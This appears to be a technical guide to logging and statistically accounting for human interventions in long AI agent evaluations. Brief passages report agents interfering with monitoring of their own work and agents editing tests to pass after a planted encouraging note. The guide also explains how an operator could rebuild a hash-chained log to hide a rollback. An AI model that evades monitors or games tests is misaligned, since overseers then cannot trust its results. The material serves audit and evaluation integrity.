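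Hawk checks a user's login and permissions before connecting to a run, but while the connection is open, any program on the user's computer can use it without a further check. A login record would therefore show whose computer sent a message but would not prove who wrote it. Checkpoints are off by default in Hawk, and METR advises users to delete old ones themselves, so whether discarded branches survive depends on each team's habits.

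METR used its own platform, Vivaria, for earlier evaluations. Hawk's documentation does not show how Vivaria stored pauses, edits and branches, so anyone relying on an older result should ask for those records separately.

A team can test its log before the first formal run, whatever software it uses. An engineer performs each of the eleven interventions on a throwaway run, and a colleague who did not watch tries to reconstruct them from the log. The team then writes manual entries for any interventions the colleague could not find.

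### How records go wrong

Interventions outside the evaluation software are the hardest to detect. An engineer might connect directly to the agent's machine, install a missing package and disconnect. Signs of this include a file that changed between two of the agent's steps, or a package that none of its commands installed. These signs justify investigation but don't prove that someone intervened, because a background job started by the agent can also change files. Operators' changes are much less likely to go unrecorded if they can reach the machine only through a tool that records their commands.

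When operators share an account, readers can't tell who acted, even from a complete log. When an operator changes a setting, Inspect takes the author's name from the operator's Git identity, which programmers use to sign their code, or from the computer's username. On a shared server, every entry might carry the name "ubuntu". Signs of a shared account include a generic name like this and a single person who appears to work day and night for two weeks. Operators can also enter any name as the author, so personal logins are more reliable than the author field.

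Some teams write their entries after they know the result. Strong signs of this are several entries written within minutes of each other just before publication, or an entry explaining an intervention that mentions something nobody knew at the time. Another sign is that all the recorded faults fall in failed runs. Suppose half of the runs succeeded and the log contains six outages, all in different failed runs. If outages were equally likely to hit successful and failed runs, the chance of this would be only about 1.6% (0.5^6). Failed runs could have had more outages because they lasted longer, but the team should check the server logs for outages in the successful runs.

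Automatic retries often go uncounted because no one has to start them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts, fails in 30%, and crashes in the other 30% because of a bug in its own code. If crashes count as failures, its success rate is 40%. Restarting each crashed run from the beginning, up to three times, raises the rate to about 57%. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of this effect and recommends comparing the results of retried runs with the rest. Inspect records retries as a list of earlier errors attached to a run, or as several logs with the same task identifier.

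Branches are often deleted through routine cleanup. Inspect deletes checkpoints by default once an evaluation completes successfully. According to UK AISI, since October 6, 2026, Inspect has also removed older interrupted logs when it cleans up after retrying a set of evaluations, although the page on handling errors still describes these logs as preserved. Unsaved data from a crashed evaluation lasts three days. A team that wants to keep discarded work should set checkpoints to "retain", turn off the cleanup, and copy interrupted logs before any retry.

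A gap in the numbering of checkpoints or branches can reveal a deletion, and so can the model provider's bill. If the agent in the example entry used its whole budget, the provider would charge for 51.9 million tokens, but the surviving branch would contain only 50 million. Scoring and other model calls can add to the bill, so the team has to subtract them first. Inspect logs each request's identifier for several large providers, so the team can match the charges to the transcripts and find the requests that belong to no surviving branch.

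## Making the record hard to alter unnoticed

Operators have the most reason to change an intervention log, and they can usually edit the file. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes later, though it doesn't prevent them. The methods are old and require few resources, but they cannot show that every intervention was logged.

### Hash chains

A digest, also called a hash, is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals whether someone has altered it. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

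In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for an imaginary run, with H standing for the hash function:

| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run starts | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Harness saves checkpoint 17 | h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) |
| 3 | Operator rolls the run back to checkpoint 17 | h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂) |
| 4 | Agent submits its work and passes all tests | h₄ = H(entry 4, h₃) |

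After the run, the operator deletes entry 3 so that the success looks unaided. If the operator does nothing else, the deletion is easy to catch. Entry 2 now comes directly before entry 4, so anyone who checks the log computes H(entry 4, h₂), and the result does not match the stored h₄.

The operator can avoid this by storing the new value in place of h₄. The log is then a valid chain of three entries with no trace of a rollback. If thousands of entries had followed the rollback, the operator would have to recompute all their hashes, which would take a laptop less than a second.

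Whether the rebuilt chain passes a check therefore depends on what someone outside the team has kept:

| Hash that an outsider holds | Does the rebuilt chain pass? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| h₂, sent before the rollback | Yes, because the rebuilt chain still contains h₂ |
| h₃ or h₄ | No, because the rebuilt chain does not contain it |

If the latest entry in a hash chain records a rollback, the operator can also delete that entry without recomputing any hashes, because no later hash depends on it.

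Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested both weaknesses on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at ten positions without repairing the later hashes, and the chain exposed the change at every position except the last event. They also made ten alternative versions of the log, each branching off at a different point and with correct hashes throughout. The chain alone exposed none of these, but comparing them with hashes stored outside the log exposed all ten.

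### Signatures and timestamps

Signing a hash requires a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who breaks into the log server but lacks the private key cannot rebuild a signed chain. An operator who holds the key can, so signatures protect a team's log better against outsiders than against the team itself.

An outside service issues a trusted timestamp, usually under the RFC 3161 standard. The team sends the service only the latest hash, not the log itself, and the service returns a signed statement of the hash and the time.

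The timestamp proves that the log existed by that time. If an operator deletes a rollback entry from the log a week after the run, the rebuilt chain can only get a timestamp from then. But the operator could write two versions on the day of the run, one with the rollback and one without, have both timestamped, and decide later which to publish. To prevent this, the team can send each hash to a named recipient who expects exactly one log per run.

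### Merkle trees

A reader needs all the entries to check a hash chain, which is a problem if some entries contain hidden test answers or confidential code. A Merkle tree lets a team prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others.

The software hashes each of the four entries above to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes these values in pairs to get H(*a*, *b*) and H(*c*, *d*), and hashes those two results together to get the root, which depends on every entry in the log.

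An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to a tree with a given root. To prove that the rollback is in the log, the team supplies entry 3 and two hashes, *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The reader hashes entry 3 to get *c*, hashes *c* and *d* together, hashes H(*a*, *b*) together with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

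A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose an outsider received the root after the third entry, H(H(*a*, *b*), *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the hashes of the entries. When the fourth entry arrives, the team supplies H(*a*, *b*), *c* and the new entry's hash, *d*. The outsider recomputes the old root from the first two and computes the new root from all three. If the operator has since removed the entry recording the rollback, no set of hashes will give both roots.

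### Anchoring

All these checks need a hash or a root that the operator cannot replace. Anchoring means placing it with an outside party. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements, which differ mainly in whom a reader has to trust:

| Where the latest hash goes | Whom or what a reader must trust | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The operator | None |
| Into a digest file that the operator signs | The holder of the signing key | Negligible |
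| To a transparency log, a public append-only log that someone else runs | The log's operator | Low |
| To a timestamp authority | The authority | Low |
| To a public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Medium |

A blockchain is arguably worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary beforehand. A developer and its evaluators can usually agree on one before a run, so a timestamp authority or transparency log should be enough for most evaluations. Emailing the latest hash to an outside reviewer also works if the reviewer keeps the message.

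### Two systems and what they cost

Two systems from September 2026 combine these methods for AI agents. In Agent Flight Recorder, the recorder writes an entry for each action, with fields for what the agent proposed, which rules the software applied, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous result, and stores the outcome on a blockchain:

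Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of the tree for batch *t* and Rₜ is the value stored on the blockchain. If an operator deletes a whole batch, the next stored value no longer matches the remaining records. The software can also encrypt each entry with a separate key, so a team can reveal three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although the paper's abstract describes them as additions. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly every hundredth event took 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction, but that is still short compared with a call to a language model.

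Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation anchoring took on a test network and estimated the fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

The batch size also determines how long an operator has to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. At one event per second, a batch of 100 gives the operator up to 100 seconds. Many long runs are slower. MatHarness made 13,679 tool calls in about two weeks, an average of one every 88 seconds, so a batch of 100 would have given the operator nearly two and a half hours. A team should therefore anchor the log immediately after every intervention as well as at regular intervals. At the estimated fees on the cheaper network, anchoring the whole MatHarness project would have cost less than a dollar.

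The other system, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), packs each run into a "capsule", a folder containing the model calls, tool calls, software versions and a list of the secrets the software removed. A separate process signs the capsule, obtains a timestamp and enters it in a Merkle log. Independent witnesses then sign the log's root. Without their signatures, a dishonest log operator could show different histories to different auditors.

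In tests, NovaFabric's verification rejected capsules with an altered field, a missing seal or an altered timestamp. The capsules averaged 76 kilobytes. The effect on running time was too small to separate from normal variation between runs, but a follow-up study found a fixed overhead of 4.56 seconds per process on one type of cloud machine and 2.19 seconds on another. A few seconds matter little in a run that lasts for hours. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not report the overhead of sealing.

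NovaFabric's tests also revealed a fault that no seal could have exposed. In an earlier version, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, although the software reported no error. After repairs, capsules contained an average of 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for. NovaFabric cannot yet record some of the missing kinds.

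Under NovaFabric's design rules, recording must never hold up the agent, so the software may drop events when its storage is full. This is sensible for thousands of routine tool calls, but interventions are rare and each one matters, so recording them should take priority. The restore command should not run if the log is unavailable, although operators should still be able to stop a dangerous agent.

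### When the log rolls back too

A rollback can accidentally erase its own record. If a checkpoint includes the log, restoring the checkpoint also restores the old log and removes every entry written since, including any description of the mistake that led to the rollback. The remaining log is a valid chain that ends earlier, and the next entry continues from there.

In the four-entry example, suppose checkpoint 17 includes the log up to entry 2. The operator writes entry 3 and then restores the checkpoint. This erases entry 3, and the agent's submission becomes the new third entry. The restore command has produced the same three-entry chain that the dishonest operator built.

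If an outsider already holds h₃, an honest team that restores the recorder along with the agent will look dishonest. Agent Flight Recorder numbers its batches, and Bindschaedler and colleagues treat two different values for the same batch number as evidence of misbehaviour. A restored recorder would reuse old numbers and soon produce such a conflict.

The log, its counter and its signing key have to be stored outside everything a checkpoint restores, preferably on another machine. Agents have interfered with the monitoring of their own work, so the log should also be somewhere the agent cannot write.

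The log keeps growing when a run returns to an earlier checkpoint. The rollback's entry needs both the hash of the previous log entry, which shows when the rollback happened, and the identifier of the checkpoint, which shows where the run continued. For example, if the run is rolled back to checkpoint 17 after entry 212, the rollback becomes entry 213 and starts branch B. Entry 213 contains the hash of entry 212, even though branch B continues from a state saved much earlier. The entries from the original branch, A, stay in the log.

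Similarly, when NovaFabric re-executes a recorded run, it creates a new capsule linked to the original instead of overwriting the original. A team could treat a restored run the same way.

### A valid log can be incomplete

A log can pass every check described so far and still omit an intervention. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and outside anchors cannot solve this problem by themselves. Applied to the claim that nobody helped an agent during a run, the argument goes as follows:

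1. A team presents a log with no interventions. The signatures are valid, the chain is intact, and the hashes match those that an outsider holds.
2. Two different histories could have produced this log. In one, nobody helped. In the other, an operator logged in to the agent's machine, repaired a file and wrote no entry.
3. A checking procedure that reads only the log receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict.
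4. If the verdict is "supported", it is wrong in the second case. If it is "contradicted", it is wrong in the first. A procedure that never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".
5. More signatures and anchors do not help, because an entry that nobody wrote does not change any of them.

The argument is sound, but it depends on its second step, which assumes that someone could help the agent without leaving a trace in any record outside the team's control. If every route to the agent's machine passes through a gateway that another organisation logs, the two histories produce different records and the argument no longer applies. Zhao notes that even an independent record may not be enough if people can bypass the gateway.

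One authentic record of a hint is enough to disprove the claim that the agent had no help, but supporting that claim requires records that would have shown any help it received.

Zhao's standard allows no errors, but a reader who accepts some risk can still learn from an anchored log. When entries are anchored promptly, an operator has to decide whether to conceal an intervention before knowing whether the run will succeed. This prevents a team from deleting awkward entries after seeing the result, but it does not stop someone who set out to deceive.

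### The 28-case experiment

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, as evidence that integrity and completeness differ. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for programming agents, then modified the harness to write false logs while it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, containing the claim that every test had passed after the agent's change.

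The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsehoods. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and a program compared them with the harness's own log. Replies missing from the harness's log were omissions, and replies that appeared only there were fabrications.

The hash chain result was predictable, because the harness computed the hashes after falsifying the text. The outside log result is more informative, and it held up in a harder test with GPT-5.5 and three harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs, then took copies of the harnesses' logs and altered each in one place. Comparison with the outside log exposed 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs.

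Having a model read the logs carefully was a poor substitute. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether the aider logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful logs.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another popular harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, the harness rejected them, prompted it for a single call, and saved neither the original reply nor the rejection. Because of this and similar rejections, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs.

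The experiment used runs of at most seven minutes, so it did not test the method on runs of several days. The comparison program checks model replies, tool commands and tool outputs, but not the prompts that the harness sends. An operator's hint reaches the model as part of a prompt, so the outside log would contain it, but the program would not flag the hint if it were missing from the harness's log. A team would need to add a check that every message to the agent after the initial instructions matches an entry in the intervention log.

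The most serious limit is that Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator and an untrustworthy harness. In an evaluation, the operator's actions are in question, and an operator who administers the outside log can rewrite it too.

### Ways to make the record more complete

Four remedies make omissions harder. They reveal different things, and each requires trust in someone else.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Cost | Whom a reader must trust |
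|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder outside the harness | Model calls, programs and file changes missing from the harness's log | About 1.2 milliseconds per model call, and 1.08 to 2.78 times the log's storage | Whoever administers the recorder |
| Model provider's copies of calls | Hints, discarded branches and deleted runs | Some work to retrieve and compare the copies | The provider |
| Registering runs before they start | Runs missing from the published results | A short message per run | Whoever keeps the register |
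| Trusted hardware | A recorder that someone has modified or switched off | Not measured in any of these studies | The chip maker, and whoever checked the recorder's code |

Dai and colleagues measured the storage used by an outside recorder. Its log needed 1.08 times the storage of the harness's log, but took 2.78 times in practice because two harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step and the recorder kept each version. The recorder should cover the agent's machine as well as the traffic with the model. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failing program test to a pass before the model saw it. The record of the model's messages contained the false pass, but the operating system's record of the test program's exit code revealed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened.

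The recorder is much more useful if someone outside the evaluation team controls it. In a company, this could be the security team, although that team would still answer to the same management. The recorder misses any help that bypasses both points it monitors, such as an operator attaching the agent's disk to another computer and editing a file there.

When an agent uses a model over the internet, the model's provider may keep copies of each request and reply, which the operator cannot change. These copies would show a rollback as two series of requests that begin with the same conversation and then diverge. Automatic retries can look the same, so a reader would have to compare the requests with the log.

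Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in their main GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. In later runs with two harnesses that stream their requests, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, or 73%. A team should test the retrieval before a long run and download the copies promptly.

This remedy fails where outsiders may need it most. A company that evaluates its own model on its own servers is both the provider and the developer, and a team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider.

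**Registering runs.** Before each run, the team sends an outsider the run's identifier, and the outsider replies with a random number that the harness puts in the first prompt. The number shows that the run began after registration. The team must later account for every registered run, so it cannot start ten runs and report only the best.

A team could still restart a failed run from the beginning and reuse its number. The provider's copies would reveal this, because the same number would appear at the start of two conversations. Exploratory runs can stay unregistered.

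Trusted hardware can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change, and can issue a signed statement of which program is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the gateway for the agent's tool calls in such an area. Readers could then check that the running program matches a published one, instead of trusting that the operator left the recorder on. Stolen keys and leaks from the protected area would remain risks.

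They leave this for future work, as does Zhang, whose software records every action that an untrusted agent takes through it. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the computer could stop the software, edit the stored entries and rebuild the Merkle tree. Operators usually have that control. Even trusted hardware would not record edits that an operator makes to the agent's files on an ordinary machine, bypassing the gateway.

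The right combination of safeguards depends on who will rely on the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For a public claim about a long run, a team should at least register the runs, anchor the log after each intervention, and give someone outside the team control of the recorder. If the model belongs to another company, the team should also keep the provider's copies. Teams can leave out trusted hardware until someone has measured its overhead on runs of this length.

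None of these remedies can establish what an operator knew when deciding to intervene. A recorder can show that the operator opened the transcript at 03:20 and restored a checkpoint at 03:31, but it would not capture a phone call in which a colleague described the agent's mistake. Readers still have to rely on the operator's own account for that field of the entry.

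## Deciding which runs count and what the help was worth

A team that has recorded its interventions still has to decide how to count the affected runs. Drug trials have the same problem when patients stop their treatment or also take another drug.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

*Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) describes a Brazilian trial that randomly assigned 1,766 patients with acute respiratory failure to either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, in which a machine assists breathing without a tube in the windpipe. Of these patients, 117 (6.6%) switched to the other treatment, some because they were getting worse and others because they could not tolerate the first one.

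An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened later. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the plan. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but dropping the patients who switched would remove many of the sickest, so the treatment could look better than it is.

For an agent, intention-to-treat means every planned run stays in the denominator. An evaluation of a single agent has no randomised groups to preserve, but excluding runs can still bias the result. Operators tend to step in when a run is in trouble, so removing the runs they touched leaves those that went well.

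Under the FDA's 1998 guidance on trial statistics, investigators can exclude ineligible patients without risking bias only if they measured the entry criterion before randomisation, detect violations objectively, check all patients equally closely, and exclude every patient found in violation. A run whose starting files were corrupt can meet the equivalent conditions, but a run that crashed in its twentieth hour cannot, because the agent had been affecting the machine until then. A team that excludes such a run needs evidence that the agent did not contribute to the crash.

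An analysis labeled "intention-to-treat" may not include every participant. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, notes that many analyses with this label exclude participants who deviated from the plan. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), many such trials also stopped following patients after they left treatment. Regulators responded by asking for a more exact description.

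### Five ways to handle an intervention

An estimand is an exact statement of the quantity a study sets out to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) asks investigators to define the estimand before they design the trial, by specifying the treatment, the patients, the outcome, how to summarise the outcome, and how to handle intercurrent events. These occur after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, if a patient in a painkiller trial takes a second painkiller, doctors can still measure the pain, but the result no longer reflects the first drug alone.

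In an agent evaluation, the model with its harness corresponds to the treatment, the tasks correspond to the patients, and the outcome might be a pass within 24 hours. A hint or a rollback is an intercurrent event. If a server failure cuts a run short, the lost result is closer to what ICH calls missing data, which would have been meaningful but was not collected.

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each answers a different question:

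| Strategy | Patient who takes extra medication | Agent that gets a hint | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final result anyway | Count the result as it stands | How often do the agent and its operators succeed together? |
| Composite | Count the medication as a failure | Count the run as a failure | How often does the agent succeed without a hint? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result had the medication been unavailable | Estimate the result had hints been forbidden | How often would the agent have succeeded alone? |
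| While on treatment | Use results from before the medication | Count progress up to the hint | How far does the agent get before anyone helps? |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would never take it | Study only runs that would never attract a hint | How well does the agent do when nobody would see a need to help? |

A team can use different strategies for different interventions. For the unaided success rate, it uses the treatment policy strategy for crash restores that give the agent no advantage, and the composite strategy for hints.

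The hypothetical strategy needs careful wording. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. Similarly, "without the rollback" could mean that the operator was not allowed to order one and the agent had to deal with its mistake. It could also mean that the agent never made the mistake, which would give a more favorable estimate.

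The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows which runs would never have received help. The runs that happened to get none are a poor substitute, especially for comparing two agents, because the weaker agent's unassisted runs may be mostly on easy tasks while the stronger agent's include difficult ones.

The treatment policy strategy can mislead when a developer wants to show that a new model is no more capable than the last one. ICH warns that in trials meant to show two treatments are equivalent, extra medication can make the groups look more alike. Help can also make two agents look more alike, as the earlier example of an adviser's hints showed. A claim that a model has not become more dangerous should therefore rest on unaided runs, or on runs where both agents received the strongest help available.

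### Twenty runs, four success rates

Suppose a team uses the earlier example protocol, which forbids hints and any rollback except a restore after an infrastructure failure. The 20 runs end as follows:

- 6 succeed with no intervention
- 2 succeed after a crash restore that gave the agent no information
- 3 succeed after an operator's rollback or hint
- 6 fail with no intervention
- 3 end early, and the team discards them as infrastructure failures

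The team could publish any of four success rates:

| Success rate | Restored runs | Runs with help | Discarded runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (11/17) | Successes | Successes | Left out | Agent and operators together, when the equipment works |
| 55% (11/20) | Successes | Successes | Failures | Agent and operators together, over all planned runs |
| 40% (8/20) | Successes | Failures | Failures | Agent without help |
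| 30% (6/20) | Failures | Failures | Failures | Agent and equipment with nobody on call |

All four calculations are correct. A team that reports its "success rate on valid runs" would get 65%, and readers would probably take it for the agent's own performance.

A per-protocol analysis would leave out the three discarded runs and the three with forbidden help, giving a success rate of 8 out of 14, or 57%. This is higher than the 55% that counts the assisted successes, even though keeping only runs that followed the rules sounds stricter, because the six excluded runs had all run into trouble.

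For a claim about what the agent can do alone, the team should lead with 40%, the unaided success rate. This assumes the two crash restores were neutral. If one of them undid a mistake, the agent got a second try, and that run belongs with the assisted ones. But 40% is too low if an impatient operator helped an agent that would have succeeded alone. The 30% figure is useful to a customer who plans to leave the agent running over a weekend, but it depends on how often this team's servers crash.

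A team that chooses among these figures after seeing them has a reason to prefer 65%, so the protocol should name the main figure in advance. ICH recommends supplementing a treatment policy estimate with the share of patients who took extra medication. Here, the team would publish the 55% and state that 3 of the 11 successes had help.

### Bounding the unaided rate

None of the four figures shows how often the agent would have succeeded without help and with working equipment, because that outcome is unknown for the three runs with help and the three discarded runs. The rate is between 40% (8/20), if all six would have failed, and 70% (14/20), if all six would have succeeded.

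These bounds assume that the two restored runs would have succeeded without the crash and that nobody interfered with the six failed runs. If a bad hint had derailed one of those six, the upper bound would be 75%.

Using the 57% success rate of the other 14 runs to fill in the six unknown results would assume that runs in trouble were as likely to succeed as runs that were going well. The FDA's 2021 edition of the ICH addendum similarly says that data from patients who did not need rescue medication may be informative, "but only under strong assumptions".

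The range from 40% to 70% covers only how these 20 runs might have turned out. Another 20 runs of the same agent would give different results. Taking the lower end of a 95% confidence interval around 8/20 and the upper end of one around 14/20 widens the range to about 22% to 85%.

The bounds are still useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the unknown results. Suppose a company adds safeguards if an agent succeeds at least 50% of the time. The agent reaches this level if at least two of the six uncertain runs would have succeeded, so the company cannot use the 40% figure to show that the agent is below the threshold. Statisticians call this kind of check a tipping point analysis.

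Rerunning the three discarded runs narrows the range. If one rerun succeeds and two fail, the bounds become 45% (9/20) and 60% (12/20). The remaining uncertainty comes from the three runs with help, and to reduce it the team has to find out how much the help affected their outcomes.

### One hint, two models

Shao and colleagues measured the effect of a hint by comparing matched runs. In 15 early runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed ten times, nine of them before reaching a key state, the point where it first sees information it must use later. The team used the transcripts to write a hint about what seemed to be blocking the model, without revealing the information itself or any later step.

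They then put both models through the frozen experiment described earlier, with a hint run, a placebo run and a run with no message on each of 92 versions of the task. The main comparison was between hint and placebo:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pairs of hint and placebo runs | 87 | 91 |
| Reached the key state with the hint | 83 (95.4%) | 72 (79.1%) |
| Reached the key state with the placebo | 57 (65.5%) | 90 (98.9%) |
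| Pairs where only the hint run reached it | 29 | 1 |
| Pairs where only the placebo run reached it | 3 | 19 |
| Completed the task with the hint | 82 (94.3%) | 28 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task with the placebo | 56 (64.4%) | 40 (44.0%) |

The hint raised the older model's chance of reaching the key state by 29.9 percentage points and lowered the newer model's by 19.8.

The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the two runs differed. If the hint had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. They split 29 to 3 for the older model and 1 to 19 for the newer one. Splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a million for the older model and four times in 100,000 for the newer one. Both probabilities are well below the strict 0.005 significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*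 (2026) sets for new causal claims in studies of people using AI.

The evidence that the hint stopped the newer model from completing the task is weaker, because the 13-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The newer model also completed the task only 36.1% of the time after reaching the key state, compared with 97.6% for the older model. Shao and colleagues do not establish why the hint hurt.

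The size of the effect also depends on the control. The older model reached the key state in 72.2% of runs with no message and 95.6% of the matching runs with the hint, a gain of 23 points instead of the 30 measured against the placebo. Comparing against the placebo separates the effect of the hint's information from the effect of the interruption. The runs with no message are the better comparison for estimating how much an operator's message raised a score, because an unaided agent would not have received any message.

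These results rule out a fixed correction for assisted scores. An evaluator who had seen only the first study might subtract 30 points from any score obtained with this hint. For the newer model's completion rate, this would turn 31% into 1%, although the model completed the task in 44% of placebo runs. For the key state, it would turn 79% into 49%, although 99% of placebo runs reached it. Dividing by a fixed ratio would also fail, because the hint raised scores in the first study and lowered them for the newer model.

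The study covers one hint, one type of task and two models from the same developer, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. The hint also came at a fixed point, and an operator who reads the transcript first might do less harm. But if a correction fails between two generations of the same model on the same task, it may not work for a different agent and a different kind of help, so a team has to measure the effect with the model, harness, tasks and help it used.

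### Randomising help during a run

Long runs offer many opportunities to help, and help may be worth more at some points than at others. At each opportunity, the software in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) records what has happened so far and what the agent is about to do, then intervenes with a probability of one half. The agent continues either way, so a single run can contribute to many comparisons.

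For a run with history *h*, the effect of intervening is

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h]

Here Y(1) is the final result if the agent gets help now, Y(0) is the final result if it does not, and E is the average over the ways the run could continue. This average depends on what operators do later, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities:

- the effect of help now, if later help remains random
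- the effect of help now, if nobody helps afterwards
- the gain from following a rule throughout the run, such as "review every order cancellation", compared with never helping

Randomisation is enough to estimate the effect when later help remains random. The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs follow the required pattern by chance. If ten more decisions follow, only one run in 1,024 will get no further help. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate these quantities with a statistical model of how the effect varies with the state of the run, and the estimates are reliable only if that model is right. They tested the model on nine rules by running the agent 456 times under each. For eight of the nine, the directly measured gain fell within the model's 95% confidence interval.

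One experiment simulated customer service, with 2,280 runs per agent. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the agent's next tool call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. GPT-5 nano's results improved when its lookups were reviewed and when its changes to records were reviewed. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

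In a simulated phone environment, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points (confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one of these tools, which builds timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The analysis covered 49 groups of decisions, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. The timestamp result is worth testing again but is not firmly established.

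Another experiment measured the effect of harmful interventions. After an agent failed an attempt at a programming problem, the software sent it either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left. The confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests the same message can have a larger effect late in a run.

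Sawarni and colleagues used fairly small models on short tasks, and the method needs many decisions to give precise results. If ten runs in a long evaluation reach the trigger for a hint and five are chosen at random to get it, the 95% margin of error on the hint's effect would be about 60 percentage points. With 50 runs in each group, it would still be about 20. Randomising is still worthwhile in a small evaluation because it stops operators from choosing which runs get help.

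### Forking from a checkpoint

A checkpoint provides a control that takes fewer resources. The team saves the run just before the operator helps, restores it several times, and gives the help to only some of the copies. The copies all start from the same situation, so neither differences between tasks nor earlier luck can affect the comparison.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this design to test explanations of why an agent failed. The software restores a run to the step before a suspected mistake, then continues it five times with a corrected action and five times with the agent's original action. It subtracts the original action's success rate from the corrected action's. The copies with the original action are needed because an agent may recover by itself, and because restoring a run can change what happens next. Comparing the corrected copies with the original failed run would attribute both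 effects to the correction.

Making the copies takes little time. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of checkpoints for programming agents, saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring it took 9.7 seconds. The average checkpoint was 14 megabytes after compression. Continuing the runs takes much longer. If an operator helps 20 hours into a 24-hour run, ten copies need at most 40 hours of agent time. Ten new runs could need 240 hours, and few of them would reach the same situation.

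In the 20-run example, suppose the team saved a checkpoint just before each of the three interventions and later continued ten copies from each without help. For the runs that had a rollback, this checkpoint has to include the agent's mistake. If one, four and seven of the copies succeed, the three assisted runs count as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 of a success. Adding the eight unaided successes and the one successful rerun gives an estimated unaided rate of 10.2/20, or 51%. If the copies are faithful, this estimate is unbiased even though operators chose which runs to help, because their choices could depend only on what had already happened.

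However, a restored copy may not match the original. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* leave out running processes and open tool sessions, so an agent that relied on a background job might fail because of the restore. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that studies measure and publish how often a restored copy and the original respond identically to a fixed series of test actions. It also warns against removing a mistake from the agent's context while leaving the damage in its files, because that would put the agent in a situation that no real run could reach.

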